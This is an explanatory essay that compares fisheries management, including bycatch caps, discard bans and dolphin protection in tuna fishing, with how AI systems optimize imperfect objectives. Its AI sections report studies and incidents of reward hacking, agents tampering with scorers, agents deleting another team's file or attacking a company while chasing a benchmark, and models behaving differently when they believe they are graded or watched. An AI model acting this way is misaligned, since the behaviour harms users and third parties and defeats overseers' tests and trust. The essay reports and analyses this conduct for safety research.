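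Other cases look more like bycatch. Suppose a coding agent changes a shared file to finish its task and breaks another team's program. The breakage doesn't help the agent, and there may have been an equally quick solution that left the other program working. A more capable agent might well cause less such damage if its designers gave it even a slight reason to avoid it.

Greater capability could also turn by-products into trade-offs, as the feed buyers did, because a more capable system can find uses for things that are worthless to a weaker one. I infer this from the two kinds of harm, and neither the fisheries record nor the theorems establish it. But it suggests that harmless or accidental side effects from weaker systems are limited evidence about stronger ones.

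### Losses that nobody can reverse

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute at its minimum can always recover. A principal who notices the problem at (10, 0) can have the optimizer give up some catch and return to (7.1, 7.1). The model does not distinguish temporary losses from permanent ones.

In Schaefer's equation a population of zero doesn't grow, so it stays at zero even if all fishing stops. In December 2023 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the Java stingaree, a small relative of stingrays, extinct. It was the first marine fish known to have died out because of people (Charles Darwin University, *A global biodiversity tipping point as first marine fish extinction declared*, 2023). *Indonesian stingray marks first marine fish extinction on IUCN Red List* (Bhandari, 2023) reports that the main pressures were intensive, unregulated fishing and the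 loss of coastal habitat. Scientists know the species from one specimen, collected at a Jakarta fish market in 1862.

Basking sharks still live in other oceans, so some may eventually return to British Columbia. A better objective could have helped the stingaree only before the last one died, and the species was officially declared extinct 161 years after the only record of it.

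## What AI systems do with incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems concern where an optimizer ends up when it can raise its proxy no further. Real AI systems usually stop earlier, so what happens along the way also matters, and researchers have started to measure it.

### Training against a learned reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers often train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a model is trained too hard to raise that score.

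Human judgements were too expensive, so the team used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The researchers tracked how far this moved the output from the model's ordinary behaviour, using a distance d (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. The gold score followed the formula

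gold score = d(α − βd)

Here α reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, their other method, the formula was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

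The best-of-n curve has the same algebraic form as Schaefer's catch curve, in which the sustained catch at fishing mortality F is F × K(1 − F/r). Both curves peak halfway to the point where they return to zero. A fleet that overfishes eventually sees its own catch fall, but in the reward experiments the proxy score kept rising after quality had peaked, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to stop.

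Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length itself, and optimization then makes answers longer than is useful. In fishing, the equivalent is a wrong measure, such as the catch rates that hid the decline of northern cod. Better measurement helped in AI too, as reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization.

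A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so size made little difference. But this compares only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

The same pattern appears in newer training methods that replace the reward model with a checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions while a cheap language model graded its answers against written criteria. Every 20 training steps, both this judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from a peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22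 points.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose, but errors that changed as the answers changed might. The researchers also found signs of template-like answers, which fit their explanation that a fixed checklist rewards the same shortcuts at every step. Hiding a random half of the criteria at each step reduced the drop on science questions from 21.5 points to 16.4. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows over-optimization, though the gains shrink with each round.

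Optimizing a proxy can lower quality without raising it first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

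An imperfect proxy does not always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so choosing the top answer is safe. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best answers is what counts, because optimization leads to those answers. A proxy that is accurate on average can therefore still mislead if it is inaccurate among them. Catch rates have a similar weakness, since they mislead most when a stock is depleted.

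### Passing the check without doing the task

An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can also find a flaw in its measure during a single task. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

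| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be noise, which suggests that an agent can be capable without cheating often.

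The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar view from its own tests, in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking only designated systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. Cheating rates didn't consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks that training methods account for much of the difference between models. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), and Claude Mythos Preview the lowest, at 7.8%, according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts.

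Cheating rates also depend on what agents are told about the check. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. A cheating rate therefore describes a model in a particular setting. Cheating is also hard to count, because human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one.

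This is a case of a wrong measure being deliberately exploited, as when skippers get around a landings quota by discarding fish. Closing the loophole should help until somebody finds another.

Gaming a measure can also harm third parties. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. If so, the harm was closer to the killing of basking sharks than to bycatch, because the agents expected the attack to help them reach their goal.

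### When a model can reason about its grader

A language model's behaviour may depend on how it believes it will be graded. Most of the fishing damage described so far did not depend on beliefs like that. The northern cod assessments of the 1980s went wrong without anyone having to mislead the scientists. Individual skippers understand quotas, and some cheat on them, but a fleet as a whole does not understand the stock assessment used to judge its effects. A trawl does the same damage to a sponge whatever the crew believes about the rules.

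In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would follow what it believed its grader rewarded over what it believed its developer wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents describing a grader that rewards completing tasks at the expense of honesty, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. In both sets of documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

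A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents taught it that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time when they taught it that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so sensitivity to what the grader rewards seems to have grown during training. Both versions came from a run without safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

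This makes the low cheating rates in Gray Swan's table harder to interpret. An agent may refrain from cheating because it is trying to do the task properly, or because it expects a grader to penalize cheating. Both kinds of agent behave the same when a competent grader is checking, but they may behave differently when none is. Some models also recognize experiments like this one as tests. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 did so and then wrote the code in the style that users supposedly preferred.

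Asking a model about its cheating doesn't give a conclusive answer. When AISI did this, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it.

Fish are hard to count, but a stock doesn't grow faster because a survey vessel is nearby. Any fisheries remedy that relies on monitoring assumes, roughly, that observing a stock doesn't change its condition. An AI system, however, may behave differently when it is observed.

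### Damage outside the task

Early tests for side effects used tiny simulated worlds. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind built a grid in which a box stood between an agent and its goal. Taking the shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it could no longer be moved, while a slightly longer route left it movable. The reward depended on the number of steps but did not depend on what happened to the box, and standard learning algorithms took the short route. Researchers have since used similar grids to test impact measures, which penalize changes to the world that a task doesn't need.

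The same problem appears in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which uses realistic software. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several programming teams shared. According to Faisal, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

Deleting the other team's file was harm by trade-off, because it directly served the goal of freeing space. The gridworld box is also a trade-off, though a small one, since sparing it takes only a few extra steps. Accidental breakage, as in the shared code file example, is closer to bycatch.

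It is much harder to find out how often agents cause such damage in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of complaints about AI agents, contains 3,607 reports from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories:

| Category | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
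| Overeagerness | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Unauthorized access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |

About 79% of the reports describe negligible damage or a recoverable loss. Another 121, or 3.4%, describe irreversible or critical harm.

Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't be used to calculate a rate without a count of the sessions that went well. The mix of categories may also be misleading, because users are far more likely to notice a missing folder than a test that an agent has rigged. Reports of destructive actions outnumber reports of reward hacking by almost three to one. Estimates of discards at sea were poor for a similar reason, and the best came from boats with observers on board. Independent reviewers could provide the same kind of evidence for AI by examining a random sample of agent sessions.

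More capable agents could do more serious damage. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acted at random, it would be unlikely to cause a disaster, because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable skill.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems have optimized proxies on large numbers of people for much longer than agents have. A 2025 study by Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for users with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more angry political posts and more hostility towards the other side, and these left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but didn't prefer the political posts it chose, so it gave them some of what they wanted at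 the expense of the rest.

That looks mainly like the trade-off described earlier over space in the feed. It is also partly a measurement problem, because people click on things they would rather not have seen. A better estimate of what users want would correct the measurement problem, but it wouldn't remove the trade-off if the company still earned more from engagement.

Maier and colleagues describe how a recommender's suggestions also change users' behaviour over time, which changes the data used in later training. A recommender could therefore appear to suit its users increasingly well partly because their habits had shifted towards what it recommends. This is loosely similar to northern cod, whose official status improved partly because of the lower B_MSY.

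### Keeping a balance and harvesting a lake

The systems described so far had objectives that left something out or measured it badly. Pihlakas and Kuriakose's 2025 BioBlue tests examined what language models do when their instructions mention everything that matters. Some tasks required a model to keep a quantity near a target, some to balance several goals, and some to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. Models often did well at first, as if they understood the task. In some long runs, they then began to increase a single quantity without limit, and they usually didn't recover.

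The closest parallel in fishing is the long delay between the treaties that mentioned dependent species and the catch limits that took account of them. In both cases, a complete written objective didn't guarantee that anyone would act on all of it. The behaviour resembles a trade-off, in which one goal gains while the others lose, but if the instructions already include all the goals, adding them can't be the remedy.

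Harvesting tests can also reveal plain bad planning. In the GovSim simulation, agents that share a lake and fish it sustainably can each catch 120 tons over the year. In the original study, *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents running on Llama and Mistral models emptied the lake in the first month and caught only 20 tons each.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that the first harvest largely decided the outcome. Groups that took more than 70% of the fish usually ran out within two months, while those that took less than half lasted the full year. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish population, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini did not.

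These failures resemble the overfishing of a target stock more than damage to seabirds or sponges. The agents did badly even when judged by their own catch, so better planning should help without any change to the objective. But planning may not be enough when several agents draw on the same resource. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), groups of agents ran down a shared energy reserve even when it refilled quickly, and more reasoning effort didn't reliably prevent this.

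## Limits on named side effects

When people know which side effect worries them, they can count it and stop the activity once the count reaches a set limit. In fishing, a bycatch cap ends the season when the fleet has caught its allowance of a protected species, even if it hasn't filled its quota for the target species.

### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose a fleet has a cap of 100 tonnes of a protected fish, and its nets bring up 2 tonnes of that fish for every 100 tonnes of target catch, a bycatch rate of 2%. Then

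target catch at closure = cap / bycatch rate = 100 / 0.02 = 5,000 tonnes

If crews halve the rate to 1%, they can catch 10,000 tonnes under the same cap. At the 2% rate, each tonne of bycatch they avoid lets them catch another 50 tonnes of the target, worth $10,000 at a profit of $200 a tonne. Without a cap, they lose little more than the time it takes to sort a tonne of unwanted fish. The cap gives crews a reason to invent cleaner gear or leave a spot where they are catching the wrong fish, and the regulator doesn't need to know in advance which method will work.

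The incentive to avoid bycatch depends on the cap being tight. If the target quota is only 4,000 tonnes, the fleet finishes the year with 80 tonnes of bycatch, which is under the cap, so avoiding some of it would have earned nothing. The incentive is also weak when many boats share one cap. With 50 equal boats, a skipper who avoids a tonne of bycatch bears the whole cost but gets only a fiftieth of the extra fishing. The skipper may earn more by fishing fast before the others use up the cap.

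### Dolphins in the tuna fishery

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna often swim with schools of dolphins. Around 1960, tuna boats began to exploit this. Speedboats chase the dolphins towards the ship, which surrounds dolphins and tuna together with a purse seine, a net that closes at the bottom. *A History of the Tuna-Dolphin Problem* (Ballance, Gerrodette and colleagues, 2021) estimates that dolphin deaths peaked at 550,000 in 1961. By 1993 the fishery had reduced eastern spinner dolphins to 44% of their original numbers, and northeastern offshore spotted dolphins to 19%.

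In 1992 the fishing countries agreed on a limit for each vessel. A boat that has killed its allowance of dolphins must stop setting nets on them, and an observer on every large boat does the counting. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission (IATTC) administers the scheme, and the IATTC's *Report on the International Dolphin Conservation Program* (2025) gives the deaths for each year since 1979, including these:

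| Year | Dolphin deaths |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 132,169 |
| 1989 | 98,451 |
| 1992 | 15,539 |
| 1993 | 3,601 |
| 2000 | 1,636 |
| 2024 | 859 |

The fleet achieved this while still setting nets on dolphins, which it did 10,554 times in 2024 and 11,175 times in 2025, according to the IATTC. The share of these sets that killed no dolphins rose from 38% in 1986 to 96% in 2024.

The vessel limits account for only part of the fall in dolphin deaths. Captains developed the main technique for releasing dolphins around 1959, because getting them out of a net took time. The ship reverses so that the far edge of the net sinks and the dolphins spill out over it. In 1971 another captain, Harold Medina, added a panel of finer mesh in which dolphins were less likely to get tangled. Deaths fell by 84% between 1989 and 1992, before the vessel limits took effect. During those years the three largest US canners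 stopped buying tuna caught with dolphins.

But deaths fell by another 77% in 1993 alone, the first year of the limits. Part of that drop could come from a change in method, since the figures up to 1992 are estimates from a sample of trips and the later ones are mostly direct counts. Still, one would expect such a drop when each captain's own season is at stake. Ballance and colleagues consider the switch to individual limits a remarkable success.

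After the United States tightened its own rules in 1981, many American boats avoided them by registering in other countries. The 1992 agreement also closed this loophole by making a boat that changes its flag keep both its limit and its count for the year.

The limits are now loose. In 2024 the fleet was allowed 5,000 dolphin deaths, about 41 per vessel, and used only 17% of that allowance. Captains still have reason to be careful, because a single disastrous set can drown hundreds of dolphins.

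It is much less clear whether the dolphins have recovered. Scientists expected the two depleted stocks to grow by about 4% a year, but surveys in 1998–2000 found no such growth. Surveys in 2003 and 2006 gave higher numbers, though the uncertainty range for the growth rate still included zero. Nobody has surveyed the dolphins since. If they had grown as Schaefer's equation predicts with r = 0.04, the spinner dolphins would have reached about 74% of their original numbers by 2025 and the spotted dolphins about 46%. US law treats a stock as depleted below 60%, so the spotted dolphins would still have been depleted even with that growth. According to *Dolphin cow-calf separation during purse seine fishing operations in the EPO*, neither stock has increased as projected, and both still count as depleted.

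The chase may do harm that observers don't record. Ballance and colleagues cite an estimate that boats chased and encircled every dolphin of the two main stocks several times a year, so even a small effect on survival or breeding could slow the population's recovery. Calves may get separated from their mothers during the chase and die later, out of sight. Changes in the ocean could also explain the slow recovery, and when researchers modelled both explanations, the data supported them equally. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers used drones to film chases on three fishing trips to find out whether calves get separated.

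Counting the deaths has also made it harder to learn how the dolphin populations are doing. According to Ballance and colleagues, putting observers on every large boat costs so much that surveys of the populations lack adequate funding. Officials therefore have no recent estimate of how many dolphins are alive, though they know almost exactly how many die in the nets. A cheaper method based on genetics may help. After a pilot with tissue from 20 dead dolphins, the researchers recommended "cautiously proceeding" to the next phase, according to the IATTC.

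### Salmon and halibut in the Bering Sea

Trawlers in the Bering Sea work under caps for salmon, halibut, crab and herring. The pollock fleet's cap for Chinook salmon is 60,000 fish in a normal year, but it drops to 45,000 if an index of Chinook in three western Alaska river systems is 250,000 fish or fewer (Federal Register, 2026). The 2025 index met that condition, so the lower cap applied in 2026.

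The rule also deals with loose caps by setting a lower "performance standard", which was 33,318 fish in 2026. A sector of the fleet that exceeds its share of the standard in three out of seven years gets a smaller cap. Boats also sign contracts with each other that reward low salmon bycatch and penalize high bycatch. The fleet caught 19,773 Chinook in 2025, well below both the cap and the 2026 standard.

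Chum salmon are harder to protect with a cap, because most of the chum in the nets are not the ones people are trying to protect. At least 80% come from outside western Alaska, and most are from Russia and Asian hatcheries. In February 2026 the North Pacific Fishery Management Council voted 8–3 to cap western Alaska chum alone at 45,000, as National Fisherman reported. Its *Information Sheet for the Bering Sea Chum Salmon Bycatch Action* (2026) explains why the council did not cap all chum. Boats trying to stay under such a cap might have avoided the hatchery fish without sparing any from western Alaska, and might have caught more Chinook as a result.

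The cap covers western Alaska chum that boats catch between June 10 and August 31 in a migration corridor north of Unimak Pass. A sector that reaches its share must stay out of half the corridor through August 31. Crews can't tell where a chum came from by looking at it, so they will rely on genetic results from earlier seasons and from samples taken during the current one. If the Secretary of Commerce approves, the cap should take effect in the 2028 season.

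Ocean Conservancy's *Fisheries Council Fails Alaska Salmon* (2026) objects that the limit is very high and that boats can still catch unlimited chum outside the corridor. The 2025 catch gives this criticism some support. The fleet caught 151,334 salmon other than Chinook that year, and if at most a fifth came from western Alaska, the new cap would not have closed anything. A fifth is about 30,000 fish, two thirds of the cap, and some of those would not have counted because of where or when boats caught them.

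Even a much tighter bycatch cap would do little by itself to increase the number of chum returning to the rivers. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Western Alaska Chum Salmon Bycatch Limit* (2026) puts the pollock fleet's share of western Alaska chum deaths at under 2% a year and identifies warmer water as the apparent cause of the decline. People who live along the rivers, many of whom can no longer fish for chum, told the council that even small increases in returning salmon would matter.

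Another weakness of a fixed bycatch limit is that, like a fixed catch, it takes a larger share of a population as the population shrinks. For years, the Amendment 80 sector, the trawl fleet responsible for most halibut bycatch, had a fixed limit of 1,745 tonnes. NOAA Fisheries replaced it with a limit that depends on two surveys of halibut abundance. Both surveys were low in 2025, so the 2026 limit was 1,309 tonnes, a quarter less than the old one. Other fleets still have fixed halibut limits that add up to 1,770 tonnes.

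Officials close a fishery when it uses up its halibut allowance, and some fisheries never open because their allowance is too small to support them. Boats that fish with pots, a kind of baited trap, are exempt. In 2025 they caught 37,446 tonnes of groundfish and killed 8 tonnes of halibut. At that rate, a 100-tonne cap would allow a catch of about 468,000 tonnes.

### The European discard ban

The European Union went further and tried to make every catch limit work as a bycatch cap. Its 2013 reform banned crews from discarding fish that have catch limits, and the ban took effect in stages between 2015 and 2019. Crews must bring these fish ashore and count them against their quotas, even if the fish are unwanted.

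Suppose a boat has quota for 500 tonnes of haddock and 20 tonnes of cod, and its nets bring up 8 tonnes of cod for every 100 tonnes of haddock. The cod quota runs out after 250 tonnes of haddock, and the boat must stop with half its haddock quota unused. Cod is then a "choke species". Before the discard ban, the crew would have thrown the extra cod overboard and kept fishing.

Governments softened the ban to avoid such closures. They exempted species that usually survive being thrown back, and allowed small amounts of discarding, generally up to 5% of the catch, where crews could not easily make their gear more selective. For some stocks in 2019, scientists advised no catch, but ministers set small bycatch quotas because a quota of zero would have shut down the mixed fisheries that also catch them.

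Compliance has been poor. In 2019, a House of Lords committee reviewed the first months of the full ban and found that boats were not running out of quota for choke species, and ports were not receiving the undersized fish that crews were supposed to land. The obvious explanation was that crews were still discarding these fish. European Commission audits also found substantial unrecorded discarding. In *The unintended impact of the European discard ban* (2021), Lisa Borges warned that the ban could lead to more fish being killed if discarding continued, because ministers had raised quotas to make room for fish that crews used to discard.

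If a tight cap makes avoiding a tonne of bycatch worth $10,000 to a crew, hiding a tonne is worth the same, and the crew will choose whichever costs less. Hiding a dead dolphin is difficult on a large tuna boat with an observer, but on most European boats nobody was watching, and discarding took only a few minutes.

### Putting a price on a side effect in training

AI researchers use a close counterpart of the bycatch cap called constrained reinforcement learning. The designer defines a reward R and, separately, a cost C that measures the side effect, and sets a ceiling d on the average cost:

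maximize E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here E means the average over everything the system does. The usual way to solve this is to combine the two into one score with a multiplier, λ:

E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Training alternates between two steps. The system changes its behaviour to raise the score at the current λ. The algorithm then raises λ if the average side effect is above the ceiling d, or lowers it, though never below zero, if the average is under d. The multiplier λ sets how heavily the side effect counts against the score, and it keeps rising until the system brings the average side effect down to d.

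In the fishing example, R is profit, C is tonnes of bycatch and d is 100. The price settles at $10,000 a tonne, the value of avoiding one tonne of bycatch. If a quota stops the fleet at 4,000 tonnes, the price is zero. With a ceiling, the designer only has to decide how much harm is acceptable and doesn't have to work out the right price beforehand, as a fixed penalty would require.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this to a language model in *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to judge separately how helpful and how harmful each answer was, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers from a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 53% to about 2.5% on their test questions.

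In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to limit over-optimization itself. They trained a model on several reward scores at once, found the point beyond which each score stopped being a good guide to quality, and used the multipliers to keep the model from pushing any score past that point. However, they needed some access to the true measure of quality to find those points.

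Later work has looked at errors in measuring the cost, since a model may seem to be under the ceiling only because of a lucky sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train against a deliberately pessimistic version of the ceiling, then check on separate data that the cost is acceptable with high probability. They tried this on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee covers sampling error but not flaws in the cost model. A system trained hard to lower its cost score may still find answers that the cost model wrongly rates as harmless, as happens with reward models.

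Constrained training is also weaker than a bycatch cap in two ways. First, it limits average harm, so a ceiling of 0.01 units per task permits a disaster of 1,000 units once in every 100,000 tasks. Second, the algorithm adjusts the penalty for harm only during training, whereas a fishing season closes when the actual bycatch reaches the cap. Software could follow the fishing rule more closely by counting, for example, the files an AI agent deletes outside its own workspace and suspending the agent when the count reaches a limit.

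### Harm that nobody listed

A cap on a side effect protects only what it covers, and it can push the harm elsewhere. When American canners refused tuna caught alongside dolphins, boats had a reason to set their nets around floating objects instead, which generally catches more sharks, turtles and young tuna. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem implies something similar for AI. If a designer caps the loss of one attribute the proxy omits, the proof still applies to every other omitted attribute without a cap, and a strong enough optimizer will drive those to their minimum values.

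Enforcing a cap also requires counting what it limits, and good counts are rare at sea. According to *Ecosystem Considerations* (Fuller, Lopez and colleagues, 2026), every trip by a large purse seiner in the eastern Pacific tuna fishery carries an observer. Industrial longliners must have observers for at least 5% of their fishing, though the commission's scientists have recommended at least 20%. Information on most bycatch species is therefore poor outside the large purse seiners. Counting should be easier with AI agents, since software can log everything they do. The hard part is deciding which of millions of logged actions did damage, and a capable agent could have as much reason as a skipper to keep some actions out of the log.

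A cap works quickly where the count is reliable. Observers on tuna boats report dolphin deaths every week, so officials can act within the season. Their action can only prevent further deaths, so it comes too late if a single event does most of the damage.

Experiments on Anthropic's Claude models show that training against a particular harm can give only narrow protection. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from a test in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. They trained the model on thousands of similar stories in which the AI behaved well. Like a ceiling or a multiplier, this method targets a named harm.

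Training the AI on cases like the test at first lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Adding examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3%, and using more of these examples lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because developers lose a test that could have revealed the problem while most of the problem remains. A cap on dolphin deaths doesn't have this drawback, because observers can still see the sharks being caught.

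The researchers got better results from less targeted training, using conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These conversations looked unlike the test, yet they produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on an audit of its general behaviour. The model seems to have learned something broader than a list of forbidden acts, whereas fishing crews haven't learned anything similar from bycatch caps. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they ran most of these experiments on smaller models, and they don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

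## Stopping short of the maximum

A fleet that fishes less hard kills fewer sharks, tows its nets over less seabed and usually leaves more food for predators, whether or not anyone has listed these as worth protecting. Managers can therefore protect species they have never thought about by aiming for less than the largest possible catch. The yield curve is flat at the top, so the first reductions in fishing lower the catch very little.

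### The price of fishing less

Suppose managers fish at a fraction d below F_MSY, which is r/2 in Schaefer's model, so that F = (1 − d) × r/2. The stock then settles at K(1 + d)/2, and the yearly catch is

(1 − d) × r/2 × K(1 + d)/2 = (1 − d²) × rK/4

Since rK/4 is the MSY, the fleet catches 1 − d² of the maximum. Fishing 10% less reduces the catch by only 1%. The table uses the stock from the earlier examples, with r = 0.4, and adds two slow-growing species with r = 0.1. The gear catches one of them half as easily as the target and the other just as easily.

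| Cut in fishing | Catch, compared with MSY | Target stock, compared with unfished | Slow species, caught half as easily | Slow species, caught just as easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | dies out | dies out |
| 20% | 96% | 60% | 20% | dies out |
| 40% | 84% | 70% | 40% | dies out |
| 60% | 64% | 80% | 60% | 20% |

Cutting fishing by 20% reduces the catch by only 4% and is enough to save the first slow species. The second survives only if managers cut fishing by more than half, which reduces the catch by over a quarter. The predators in the earlier food-web example still disappear after a 20% cut, at F = 0.16.

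A margin also protects the target stock from bad estimates. If managers think the stock is twice its true size and aim for 60% of F_MSY, they actually fish at 120% of it. The stock then settles at 40% of its unfished size, and the fleet still catches 96% of the maximum. With a target of F_MSY, the same error would send the stock towards zero.

But the curve is just as flat on the other side of the peak. Fishing 20% harder than at the peak also yields 96% of the maximum, with fewer fish in the water and higher costs. So the flat top can tempt managers to allow a little more fishing as well as a little less.

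### Pretty good yield

The fisheries scientist Alec MacCall introduced the term "pretty good yield" for catches near the maximum. Hilborn (2010), in *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes*, defined it as at least 80% of MSY and found that stocks generally provide it anywhere between 20% and 50% of their unfished abundance. In Schaefer's model the range would be 28% to 72%. Hilborn's range is lower because the yield in many other models peaks well below half of unfished abundance. Hilborn concluded that keeping stocks at 50% for the sake of the ecosystem would reduce the catch only a little. But a stock at 20% also gives a pretty good yield, so the definition doesn't settle which end of the range managers should choose.

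In their 2015 letter to the European Commission, Sidney Holt and Rainer Froese proposed a cautious target of about 0.6 times F_MSY, according to Pauly and Froese. The accompanying graph showed a catch of 95% of the maximum at that target, whereas Schaefer's model gives 84%. In 2011, Froese and several colleagues had published a proposal to aim for a stock 30% larger than B_MSY and a catch of 91% of MSY, which is exactly the catch Schaefer's model gives for a stock of that size. Fishing would stop if the stock fell below half of B_MSY. They calculated that these rules could have prevented the collapse of North Sea herring in the 1970s.

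Holt and Froese's 95% was probably more accurate for many European stocks than Schaefer's 84%. In *Fishing for MSY*, Rindorf, Cardinale and colleagues (2017) simulated 19 stocks for 150 years, with 1,000 versions of each to allow for natural variation and assessment errors. On average, fleets could fish at 0.67 to 1.4 times F_MSY and still land at least 95% of the maximum. Schaefer's model gives a narrower range, 0.78 to 1.22.

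Fishing at the lower end of that range left 1.9 times as much spawning stock as fishing at the upper end. Rindorf and colleagues also found that fishing at F_MSY kept the chance of falling below the stock's safety limit within 5% for 81% of stocks, but fishing at the upper end did so for only 44%. The stocks that exceeded 5% were mostly of small and medium-sized species, which gain less weight after the fleet starts catching them and so depend more on each new generation.

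### A margin for several species at once

Thorpe, Jennings and Dolder (2017), in *Risks and benefits of catching pretty good yield in multispecies mixed fisheries*, simulated 21 interacting North Sea species. When the fleet fished all of them at the upper ends of their 95% ranges, the total catch rose only marginally above its level at F_MSY, while the risk of collapses rose substantially. At the lower ends, all the risks fell markedly and the catch changed little.

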